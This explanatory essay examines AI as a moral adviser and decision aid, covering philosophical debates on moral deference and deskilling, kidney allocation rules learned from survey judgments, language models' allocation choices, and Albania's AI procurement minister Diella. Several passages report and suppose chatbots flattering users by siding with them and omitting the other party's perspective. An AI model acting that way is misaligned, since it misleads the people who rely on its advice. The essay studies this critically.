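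The philosopher Alison Hills thinks such a person lacks moral understanding, even if her judgment is correct. Someone who understands why an action is right can explain it in her own words and work out what to do in a slightly different case. If the brother mentions that he had been paying for their mother's medicines, a sister who understands her own principles can see that this should count in his favour, while one who merely deferred has to consult the program again. Hills believes good character depends on this understanding, so people have reason to think moral questions through themselves even when somebody else is more likely to get them right.

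Another philosopher, Sarah McGrath, has asked why moral deference seems odd when other kinds don't. Believing a bridge is safe because an engineer said so seems normal, but believing that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable person said so seems stranger. McGrath distinguishes this pure moral deference from cases in which the other person knows more of the non-moral facts.

By that test, Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser looks better than a chatbot. It relies on the sister's principles and supplies local rents, carers' wages and arithmetic, which she doesn't need to work out herself to act well. If it also showed her the formula, she could explain the result to her brother. If she asks a chatbot what would be fair, it has to supply the principle too, so following its answer is much closer to pure deference.

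Giubilini and Savulescu also point out that people already rely on those they admire, and ask themselves what such a person would do. This is a good reply when someone's own interests are involved. A woman who knows she tends to favour herself has reason to give a wise friend's opinion more weight than her own, much as a judge withdraws from a case involving her own shares. The woman understands why she shouldn't trust her own judgment, even if she doesn't understand all of her friend's reasons.

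The reply depends on her being able to tell who is wise. She has had years to watch how her friend treats people, and the friend may also know her brother. People seem to be bad at choosing a wise chatbot, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study placed more moral trust in the one that flattered them.

People can also choose an adviser for the advice they expect. Liu and colleagues compare users of an artificial adviser to a young man in a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, who couldn't decide whether to go to war or stay at home with his mother. Sartre's view was that someone who picks a particular priest to consult already knows roughly what the priest will say. Chatbots make it cheaper to look around. If each model had a 51% chance of siding with a user who was in the wrong, and the models' answers were independent, the chance that at least one of three would support her is

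1 − 0.49³ ≈ 88%.

Models with similar training give similar answers, so the true figure would be lower. But she can also ask the same model again in different words.

A more modest proposal is that machines should inspire people's own moral thinking by offering arguments, examples and options, and leave the verdict to the user. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser could partly work this way, because they would let it present a ranked list of options. They also welcome advice that seems wrong at first. A utilitarian whose adviser tells her to give away most of her income may decide to give more than before, or may conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for this process of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit each other.

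This keeps the user thinking, but a selection of arguments can steer her as much as a verdict can. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A list of considerations that left out the brother would push the sister in only one direction. A developer also cannot stop people from treating suggestions as authoritative just by presenting them modestly. Participants who thought an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced their judgments just as much.

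### Losing a moral skill, or practising it

Hills's concern applies to a single decision, but Shannon Vallor, a philosopher and one of Liu's co-authors, worries about the cumulative effect of many. When factories automated, machinists and craftsmen lost skills they no longer had a chance to practise. Vallor thinks moral judgment is also a skill people acquire through practice, and calls its loss moral deskilling. A woman who consults an AI adviser about every quarrel may get worse at noticing when her brother is hurt, an ability she will need when she has no time to ask.

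This is an argument from analogy, and how well it applies depends on how people use the advice. The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers think an adviser like Giubilini and Savulescu's leaves the user too passive, because she only has to decide whether to follow its advice and needn't see how the advice connects with her values. Liu and colleagues agree that deskilling is a danger, but they doubt that people will simply obey. Users may accept advice when it matches what they already wanted, and otherwise ignore it or look for a second opinion. Someone who does this still makes her own decisions, so she may lose less skill. But she doesn't become less biased, and she gets an impartial-sounding justification for what she already wanted to do.

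Lara and Deckers would have the machine question the user instead, as Socrates did. It would ask what the user means by "fair", what evidence she has, and whether her conclusion follows from it. For the sister, the most useful question might be whether she would accept the same division if her brother had done the caring. This question is the most likely to expose a principle she chose because it benefits her, but an adviser that takes her principles as given has no reason to ask it. Klem and Peters tested the models in much the same way, by telling each story from the other side. Answering for herself also gives the sister the practice that Vallor thinks people need.

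She can say yes without giving anything up, and may sincerely believe it. It is harder to evade questions about what she has said or done, such as why she told her cousins to divide their estate equally. Questions can also flatter, since a model trained to please might ask how hard the four years of caring had been and never ask about the rent. If users prefer to be told they are right, they will probably prefer gentle questions too, and the provider will have the same reason to supply them.

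An experiment could test whether a questioning adviser trains moral judgment. One group would discuss conflicts with a Socratic adviser for several weeks, while another received ready-made verdicts. Everyone would then judge new conflicts without help, with half of each group hearing one side's account and half hearing the other's. If the questioning worked, the first group's verdicts should depend less on which side they heard than the second group's.

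## Allocating kidneys by a rule learned from the public's judgments

An adviser for one person can take its principles from that person, but donated kidneys are allocated on behalf of a whole community, whose members disagree about which patients should come first. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose learning a rule from the public's judgments. They describe a surgeon who got a call at three in the morning after a donor had died, and who had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Ethics committees have more time, but their members may defer to one another and may not share the values of the people who pay for the hospital.

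### From survey answers to a rule

The method starts by asking people, including doctors and hospital administrators, which features of patients should affect who gets a kidney and which should not. Researchers merge answers that mean the same thing, clarify vague ones and add features that ethicists have proposed. New participants then check the edited list. In early surveys, almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success, and the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. Most thought past smoking and alcohol abuse should count. Criminal records and dependent children were more controversial.

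People are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should weigh, so the researchers next ask them to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. One patient might stand to gain more years of life, while the other has waited longer. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which helps show which differences they consider too small to matter. A computer then finds the model that best predicts each person's choices. Giving each feature a simple weight may not be enough to predict them, because features interact. Having five children might count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

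The researchers then estimate what each person would have said if better informed, less confused and less biased, much as Firth's ideal observer would judge. Finally, they can combine the individual models into one for the group. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave open how to do this, because there are several methods and it isn't clear which is best.

They want the program to advise doctors, not replace them. The surgeon could compare his choice with the program's prediction of what he would say when rested and informed, and think again if the two differed. In some parts of transplant medicine, however, an algorithm already picks the patients.

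### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. If a husband can't donate to his wife but can donate to a stranger, and the stranger's sister can donate to the wife, the two pairs can swap. With many pairs, only a computer can find the swaps that produce the most transplants. Several sets of swaps may tie for the most transplants, and a standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's judgments to break these ties. Their algorithm never reduces the number of transplants to help a favoured patient.

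The researchers first asked 100 people which features should and should not affect priority. They used the three most popular features to create eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Another 289 people then chose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness was chosen in 94.0% of comparisons, while the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had cancer in remission was chosen in 6.4%.

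The researchers combined these answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. It gives every patient *i* a score *p*ᵢ, so that a randomly selected person prefers patient *i* to patient *j* with probability

*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

Among the patients without cancer, the 30-year-old heavy drinker scored 0.103 and the 70-year-old light drinker 0.070. The model therefore predicts that about 60% of people would choose the younger patient. But when the algorithm breaks a tie between them, it always picks the younger patient, so the other 40% of people have no influence. The size of the gap between scores also hardly matters. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, almost the same patients got kidneys.

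In simulations covering five years, both algorithms matched about 62% of pairs. The standard one matched all eight types of patient at about the same rate, while the new one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this difference was among pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. The public's disapproval of drinking therefore barely changed the chance of a match for a heavy drinker in an easily matched pair, but greatly reduced it for someone who drank just as much in a hard-to-match pair. Nobody taking the survey could have foreseen this.

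*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) argues that questions about individual patients confuse means with ends. It proposes asking people what they want the whole system to achieve and having a computer work out how to achieve it. Someone who picks the 30-year-old may want to save as many years of life as possible, but another policy may save more. People who saw a policy's likely results could also object if most of the harm fell on one blood group.

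Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices into one set of scores, whereas WeBuildAI, a 2019 project, kept people's models separate. *WeBuildAI participatory framework for algorithmic governance* describes how the people with a stake in an algorithm each build a model of their own views, and the models then vote on their behalf. The researchers tried this on a service that transports donated food, where the fairest match isn't always the most efficient. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and procedural fairness improved. These results are a good reason to involve people, but a group can be confident in its models and still share a prejudice.

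The method of combining can decide who gets the kidney. Suppose 60 people rate patient B's claim 2 points above patient A's, while 40 people rate A's claim 8 points above B's because A has young children. B wins a vote by 60 to 40. If the system averages the ratings instead, A wins by

(40 × 8 − 60 × 2) / 100 = 2 points.

Voting doesn't account for how strongly the minority feels. Averaging does, but it rewards people who exaggerate, as it would if a brother and sister shared an adviser.

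### Fixing the rule before the patients are known

Even a crude rule has an advantage over the surgeon, because its designers set it before anyone knows which patient it will favour. The surgeon may favour a patient he likes, and a rich patient's family may pressure the hospital, but neither can easily change weights that came from a survey two years earlier. Outsiders can also inspect the rule and simulate its effects before a hospital uses it.

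A rule learned from the public's judgments protects against favouritism towards individuals much better than against favouritism towards groups. People who take the survey don't know who will need a kidney, but they do know which groups they belong to. A lifelong teetotaller can support a rule against heavy drinkers at no personal risk. Judgments about a rule favouring the young are closer to impartial, because a 30-year-old who supports it accepts a lower priority for herself at 70. However, a 70-year-old who opposes it knows that she would benefit if it were rejected.

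The protection also disappears if somebody can adjust the weights after seeing the waiting list. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees set the weights in most exchanges, often by an opaque process. A hospital could apply new weights only to patients who join later, so that nobody could change the rule for a patient already on the list.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

People often expect that combining many judgments will cancel out individual failings. This is true of random errors. Suppose that two patients have equally strong claims, and 100 people each estimate how many points stronger the first claim is. The correct answer is 0. Each person makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them are within 10 points of the truth. Overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, and the average has a standard deviation of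 only

10 / √100 = 1 point.

Now suppose that everyone is also prejudiced against the second patient by 5 points. All the estimates shift in the same direction, so the average is wrong by 5 points, give or take 1. Asking 10,000 people would reduce the random error to 0.1 points but leave the 5-point prejudice unchanged.

Combining people's judgments can make a shared prejudice more harmful. One person from this group, deciding alone, would favour the first patient about 69% of the time. In the other 31% of cases, random error would outweigh the prejudice and the second patient would get the kidney. The average of all 100 people would favour the first patient almost every time. Random errors are also unfair, but they don't keep hurting the same people.

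### Correcting a prejudice that everyone shares

Nobody can tell from the average alone that it is 5 points off. To find the error, somebody has to compare people's judgments with a standard that the prejudice hasn't affected. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg look for that standard in people's other judgments. If participants say that wealth shouldn't matter but tend to choose richer patients, the researchers can follow the stated view and leave wealth out of the patient descriptions, so that it cannot directly affect the choices.

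It can still have an indirect effect, because a postal code may reveal a patient's wealth or race. The researchers would therefore also compare how often black and white patients get a kidney when their other features are the same, and adjust the model if the rates differ. Whoever runs this test has to decide which other features to hold constant. People with better doctors may be diagnosed earlier and join the waiting list sooner, and a comparison of patients with equal waiting times would miss that advantage. The tester therefore has to judge whether waiting time is a fair criterion or partly a result of unequal care.

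Ignorance is easier to correct. The researchers could give participants different amounts of information, measure how their choices change, and predict what the uninformed participants would have chosen had they known more. For instance, people might give less weight to skin cancer in remission once they learned the prognosis. Confusion might show up in a similar way, if someone gives a feature a great deal of weight when comparing patients on nine features but not when comparing them on three. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that they haven't tested all of these ideas.

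None of this helps correct a prejudice that people endorse. Most participants think that past alcohol abuse should count against a patient. Removing their 5 points would introduce an error if they are right. But if they are wrong, surveying them again may not reveal it, because the same people supply both the judgments and the standard for correcting them. Former heavy drinkers could object that the view is a prejudice, but the majority who hold it would outvote them.

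In practice, the researchers make much of the decision. Freedman and colleagues gave age as an example in their instructions, which they acknowledge probably helped make it the most popular feature, with 80 people wanting to count it. They also used only three features, which left out dependants, although 18 people wanted to count them and only 5 wanted to exclude them. They presented their work as a proof of concept, and think a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. Wider participation would bring in more objections, but someone would still have to rule on them. A legislature could forbid certain features whatever the survey found, and the rule would then partly reflect the legislature's judgment instead of the public's.

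### People who change their own answers

The method also assumes that people have settled views to collect. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing people the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time in clear cases and 10% to 18% of the time in controversial ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found a similar range, 6% to 20%, among 404 people who completed three to five sessions.

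Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and they were most inconsistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Some may have been indifferent between the patients, which would make their inconsistency more understandable, but who gets the kidney still matters to both patients.

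Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session. Two models of the same person predicted the same choice for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 74% for models of different people. People seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. Part of the mismatch between models of the same person arises because each was fitted to only a few dozen answers. When the researchers generated answers from a perfectly consistent set of rules, models fitted to those answers still predicted the same choice only about 88% of the time.

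If people waver at random, averaging their answers removes most of the effect, but it can't settle a close result. In one case, 52.9% of all answers favoured patient A. The 52 participants differed so much that the sampling error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so another 52 people might easily have favoured patient B. A rule that always gave the kidney to A would turn a near tie into a firm priority.

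Other changes are systematic. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and looked for a shortcut. The first explanation favours using their later answers and the second their earlier ones, but we can't tell from the choices alone which is right. Asking people why they changed their minds would help.

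### Asking a language model instead

A hospital could ask a language model instead of surveying the public. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the cases that people had judged in earlier studies. The models generally chose the same patient as most people when the patients differed only in age or drinking, but not when the patients differed only in the number of dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer dependants.

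The differences grew when features conflicted. People usually put youth ahead of light drinking, while many of the models did the opposite. Some models let a single feature decide. Both DeepSeek models, for example, consistently chose the younger patient, however much that patient drank. The models matched people closely in cases where nearly everyone agreed, but often went against the majority in cases that divided people. Each model's answers also varied far less than people's did. In one set of 14 cases, 17.3% of people's answers differed from the most common one. When the researchers put the same cases to each model repeatedly, only 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers differed from its usual choice. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option.

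In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce found nearly the reverse. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on cases in which one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet might have contributed to the illness. The models rated that patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models mostly chose random allocation. Extended reasoning, if anything, made them more likely to do so.

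The two studies used different models, and the later study drew attention to blame, so either difference could explain the change. Some philosophers would also think the models were fairer than the public in not penalizing drinkers. But a hospital that wanted to follow its community's views would have got the wrong rule both times. The rule might also change when the provider updated the model, even if nobody in the community had changed their mind.

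Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether language models could learn one person's priorities from examples. Each of 132 people had judged 40 cases that varied in age, drinking and dependants. The researchers put 20 of each person's decisions into the prompt and asked eight models to predict the other 20. For comparison, they fitted two much simpler programs to the same 20 decisions.

| Predictor | Must choose a patient | May also flip a coin |
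|---|---|---|
| Language models without examples | 54–64% | 41–52% |
| Language models with 20 examples | 51–64% | 43–54% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | 77% | 71% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | 82% | 76% |

The examples did not improve the models' average accuracy when they had to choose a patient, which was 58.6% without examples and 58.4% with them. The examples must have contained enough information for higher accuracy, because the small neural network reached 82.4% with the same ones. The network may not have had much room to improve, since people change their own answers in hard cases.

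The most likely explanation is that the small network started with no priorities about drinking or having children, so 20 decisions were enough to set them. The language models already had strong priorities, and giving them examples did little to change these. Further training did change them, and Qwen-3-14B's accuracy on new cases rose from 58.0% to 76.7% after training on 3,960 decisions from the whole group. But the trained models still tended to choose a coin flip in the wrong cases, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people had chosen one.

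These models date from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest, improved the most with the examples, from 58.5% to 64.2%, so current models may well do better. Designers can still use the comparison as a check. If a small program fitted to a person's choices predicts those choices better than a language model does, there is little reason to let the language model represent that person.

### One model standing in for many people

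A community could end up following a single model without anyone deciding that it should. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. They worry that if many people consult the same or similar models, their decisions will become alike in ways that don't reflect those people's values.

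One drawback is that shared errors don't cancel out. In the averaging example, combining 100 people's answers reduced the error from 10 points to 1 because their errors were independent. If all 100 adopted the answer of one model as error-prone as each of them, their average would still err by 10 points. Even if everyone moved only halfway from their own answer to the model's, the average would err by about 5. A survey would still record 100 opinions, and their close agreement would make the result look more reliable than it was.

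Better accuracy doesn't necessarily solve this. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research on "algorithmic monoculture", according to which society can be worse off when many deciders use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any of them would be alone. The people who disagree are often the ones who notice a mistake. In the case that split people 52.9% to 47.1%, the answers of a model that always chose the same patient would not show that 47.1% disagreed, so the losing patient would have no evidence that the decision was close.

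A public rule for allocating kidneys should apply the same weights to every patient, because a patient's chances shouldn't depend on which surgeon is on call. If the weights come from a survey, people first state their conflicting judgments, and the designers then have to settle the disagreement openly. When people rely on a single AI model instead, its developer's training choices have already settled the disagreement, and users may mistake the result for neutral information.

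No one knows how far this has happened. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue for research on it and acknowledge that most studies measure whether people consult AI, or would be willing to, rather than whether they defer to it. They expect the effect to be weaker where people use a variety of models, get personalised answers or have other sources of advice. Advice from a model could even increase diversity by exposing people to ideas they would not otherwise meet.

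After years of discussing moral questions with a chatbot, people may answer a survey about who should get a kidney using priorities they picked up from it, and researchers would record those priorities as the public's. Banning chatbots during the survey would stop participants from copying answers, but it wouldn't undo the earlier influence on their opinions.

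## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

Governments award contracts and hospitals allocate kidneys by ranking competing claims under a rule. A hospital can fix its rule before anyone knows which patients will need a kidney, but an official who sets the rules for a building contract often knows which firms will bid and may be tempted to favor one. Albania's government has said it will address this temptation by using an AI system called Diella in public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and construction.

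### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. By September it had helped issue about 36,600 digital documents, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*. On 11 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his new cabinet as minister for procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes its main job as overseeing tenders for public contracts by assessing each firm's bid independently and objectively. Associated Press' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* quotes Rama's promise that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Ministries were to hand over their procurement decisions to Diella gradually.

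Gazmend Bardhi, an opposition politician, called the appointment potentially unconstitutional, and legal experts said that Diella's status needed clarification. A parliament can question a human minister and prosecutors can charge one with a crime, but neither step would have much effect on a program. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

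### No tenders awarded so far

As of 17 November 2026, Diella had not awarded any tenders, and the government had not yet built the system it would need to evaluate bids. The target date has slipped since October 2025, when Rama was aiming for an AI procurement system in 2026, according to Periskopi's *Rama* (2025). At a 2026 press conference transcribed by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, he said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had raised no objection to them, and that building could begin. In July, he expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026). The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice, says the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement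 by the autumn of the following year, which appears to mean autumn 2027.

The government presented a new model of centralized purchasing on 17 November 2026, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella took part through a video message. The reform gives a specialised state body, the Central Purchasing Operator, the job of buying for ministries. In his speech, reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama says that the government is now ready to start building the AI system and that Diella is still being prepared for its tasks. The same day, the public broadcaster announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, in Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

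The government has also been inconsistent about how much Diella would decide. 24 ore's *Rama*, published earlier that month, reports that Rama wanted a procurement process run entirely through AI. But the official account of the 17 November event promises that humans will continue to make the decisions. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* quotes him as saying on another occasion, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" In a speech marking thirty years of public procurement, published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, he said that the competent commission would continue to make the final decision, using information from Diella.

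This largely answers the constitutional objection, because people would keep the legal power to award contracts. But it also gives up much of the original promise. If officials make the final decision, Diella is an adviser rather than an AI proxy, and firms can still bribe the officials.

At least one outside assessment was more favorable. In a December 2025 analysis, experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations found that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, according to the news site Charter97. That finding is hard to reconcile with Rama's own statements, unless the experts meant help with paperwork. They still called Albania's overall compliance with EU procurement standards "problematic".

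### The investigation of Diella's builder

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with Microsoft. AKSHI reports directly to Rama, as Anliker explained in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. In December 2025 the authorities placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. According to Tirana Times, this was the first time Albanian prosecutors had treated public procurement as an organized crime operation.

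The prosecutors allege that senior AKSHI officials rigged tenders in favour of a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises these allegations from an August investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of journalists. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The tenders under suspicion did not cover Diella's development.

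By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They had also charged two technology company owners, but had not indicted anyone. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. On 12 October the former director was still under investigation, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* adds that she had to report to prosecutors twice a month. None of these reports describes a trial or a verdict.

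Rama first responded that people would have to wait and see. In the anniversary speech, he argued that isolated episodes show the state's determination to fight corruption and do not cast doubt on its progress. In November he compared flawed tenders that make the news to one failed operation, which gets more attention than 60,000 successful ones. The comparison is not fair, because operations mostly fail more or less at random, while anyone who rigs tenders has a reason to choose valuable ones. A few bad cases could therefore involve a lot of money.

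Giving AKSHI this job was risky even if every accusation turns out to be false. The agency buys a lot of technology, so it might have been running a system that judged its own tenders. Unlike a judge with a stake in one case, an agency that operates the software for every tender cannot easily withdraw from its own.

### How people can steer an automated tender

The Albanian Mechanism reports in *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* that prosecutors concluded the group controlled tenders from the drafting of the terms and criteria onwards. They also found that labelling contracts "classified" served to disqualify other bidders. If they are right, much of the rigging happened before anyone compared bids, so a program that compared them perfectly would not have prevented it.

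The specification describes what the state wants to buy. An official can favour a friend's firm by requiring a feature that only its product has, such as an unusual battery life for a laptop. Rama expects Diella to take over drafting specifications and calculating the "limit fund", the most the state will pay. This might reduce favouritism, because software could compare a draft with hundreds of earlier ones and flag strange requirements. But somebody would still have to tell Diella what the ministry needs, and could include the unusual battery life in that request.

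The criteria determine how the program ranks the bids that meet the specification. Suppose it scores each bid out of 100 by the formula

*w* × 100 × (lowest price / firm's price) + (1 − *w*) × quality,

where *w* is the weight on price and quality is also marked out of 100. Firm A offers to do the work for €1 million and scores 60 for quality. Firm B, which belongs to the official's friend, asks for €1.2 million and scores 90.

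| Weight on price | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88.0 | 85.3 | A |
| 65% | 86.0 | 85.7 | A |
| 60% | 84.0 | 86.0 | B |

Firm B wins whenever price counts for less than about 64%. All three weights look reasonable, and an official could defend 60% by saying that quality matters. An official who can guess roughly what the two firms will offer can therefore choose the winner by choosing the weight, even if the program applies the formula without any bias or error.

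People could also tamper with the data Diella uses. Rama says it will collect information about firms from more than 40 public registries, so that officials can no longer tamper with firms' documents. That would prevent one kind of fraud, but it would give anyone able to alter the registries more reason to do so. If the tax registry wrongly showed that a firm had an unpaid debt on the day a tender closed, the program might exclude the firm automatically, and a correction the next week would come too late.

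People who run the system might be able to rig a tender without changing the program. An administrator who could read sealed bids before the deadline could tell a friend how much to bid, and the program would correctly identify the friend's bid as the cheapest. The government has since set up Albanian Digital Solutions, a wholly state-owned company that will operate alongside AKSHI. Rama wants it to recruit the best specialists and pay them more than any other company does. Good pay may make bribes less tempting, but the new company has the same owner as the old agency, so it is no more independent of the government whose contracts the system would handle.

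The commission that makes the final decision could depart from Diella's ranking to help a favoured firm. It could also approve the ranking without checking it, as clinicians might approve a prediction they felt bound to follow. Requiring written reasons for every departure would discourage such favouritism but probably encourage approval without checking.

Losing bidders can appeal, and Rama says that anyone with an objection will be able to have the whole process reviewed manually. This is a strong safeguard against a faulty program, but the alleged kidnapping suggests that someone could defeat it by frightening a rival out of appealing, without touching the software or bribing an official. A reviewer might then never see the record, however good it is.

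### Fixed criteria and a record

Rama makes a better case for automation when he talks about the scale of procurement than when he promises perfection. Albania runs thousands of tenders a year, and the thousands of people involved all have to be honest and competent. He also says the region has an "overwhelming density of personal connections", which makes it hard to build an impartial state. An official who evaluates bids in a small town may know every bidder and owe one of them a favour. A program that applied published criteria would remove that official's discretion over the result and treat the hundredth bid the same way as the first.

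Published criteria also force people to be explicit, which seemed to discourage cheating in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments. An official can quietly mark down an unwelcome bid without ever spelling out the favour. Rigging published criteria requires writing a condition that only one firm can meet, which rivals and journalists can see.

The second advantage is a record of how each tender was decided. Rama told sceptics, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that every step would be auditable and every output traceable. Auditing a single tender would be of limited use, because in the example above it would show that the program had followed the formula. Auditing many tenders could reveal far more. Auditors could rescore 200 past tenders with a standard weight of 65% on price and see which winners changed. If 30 changed, and 25 of those contracts had gone to the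 same firm, the auditors would have good reason to look at who had set the weights.

Paper files could in theory support the same check, but it would take so long that hardly anyone would attempt it, whereas with a complete digital record it might take an afternoon. The check is only as independent as the people who can run it, so journalists and losing bidders would need access to the full data. If only the provider held the record, the provider could also leave things out. In the *New York Times* report *Diella's creators accused of corruption*, Jakes raises the related worry that people could program the system to ignore evidence or feed it inaccurate data.

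Automation also concentrates the risk of corruption, because someone who controls the program can affect every tender, not just the few that one corrupt official could. It may still be worthwhile, since a single system is easier to monitor than thousands of officials, provided that the people who monitor it don't report to the people who run it.

### Evidence from reforms without AI

Albania has changed its procurement system a great deal without AI, and the government's figures suggest progress. Procedures without open competition fell from 31% in 2012, shortly before Rama took office, to 2.4% in 2025. About 23% of contracts had a single bidder, compared with an EU average of 32.3%, and tenders attracted an average of 3.7 bidders, compared with 3.2 in the EU. SIGMA, which assesses public administration for the EU, gave Albania's procurement system 81 points out of 100, the highest score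 in the region.

These are mostly measures of competition, and corruption can continue while they improve. If a criminal group entered two of its own firms in a tender and frightened off everyone else, the statistics would show two bidders. The alleged AKSHI scheme also dates from the period when the figures were improving. A report by EU officials in November 2025 found "some progress" against corruption but said it was "still widespread in vulnerable sectors", according to Charter97.

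The fall from 31% to 2.4% also counts procedures, whatever they are worth. Imagine 1,000 procedures, of which 24 have no competition. If each of the 24 is worth 50 times as much as an ordinary one, they account for

(24 × 50) / (24 × 50 + 976) ≈ 55%

of the money. Nothing suggests that the real share is this high, but the government's percentage cannot rule it out. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that the accusations include secret tenders justified by national security, and contracts of that kind could be both few and large.

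The figures also don't show how much of the progress came from putting procurement online. Over the same years, the government rewrote the law to match EU directives and trained officials. More recently, it moved purchasing out of the ministries to a central body. This directly reduces a conflict of interest, because ministers who no longer run tenders have fewer ways to reward friends. It requires neither AI nor online procurement, but it gives the people in the central body more power. None of this progress depended on Diella, so it is weak evidence that an AI system would reduce corruption further.

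### A machine without motives

In speeches, including one to parliament, the government had Diella's avatar claim to have "no personal ambitions or interests". Many people seem ready to believe this of a machine. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) examines "moral compliance", which means upholding rules that somebody else has already made, rather than resolving the moral dilemmas in which people usually distrust machines. Diella would have a similar role in evaluating bids.

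In the first experiment, 259 participants read about a company that made athletic shoes and wanted to avoid unethical suppliers. Either an AI called Evalu8 or a human executive checked that its factories followed the rules. Participants were slightly more willing to buy the shoes if the AI did the checking (4.88 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.53 for the executive). A second experiment, with 396 students, found similar differences for milk and T-shirts.

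The third experiment used a bank as the company and asked 299 people to rate how strongly they suspected the checker of ulterior motives. The human scored 4.36 and the AI 3.02, a difference that statistically accounted for part of participants' preference for the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people think a machine can't want money or status, so they don't expect it to bend a rule to get them.

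The human in these experiments had an obvious conflict of interest. Participants read that the company paid its executives according to its profits, so they had reason to suspect an executive who could raise profits by overlooking a violation. A salaried inspector from outside the company might have compared more favorably with the AI. The experiments measured only what people believed, not whether an AI would enforce the rules more honestly.

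But participants who read about the AI also knew how the executives were paid. Those executives would presumably have chosen the AI, and could have had it set up to miss problems that were expensive to fix. Participants seem to have given this possibility less weight than the executive's own temptation. Albanians who judge Diella by its lack of ambition could make the same mistake about the officials who write its criteria and run its software.

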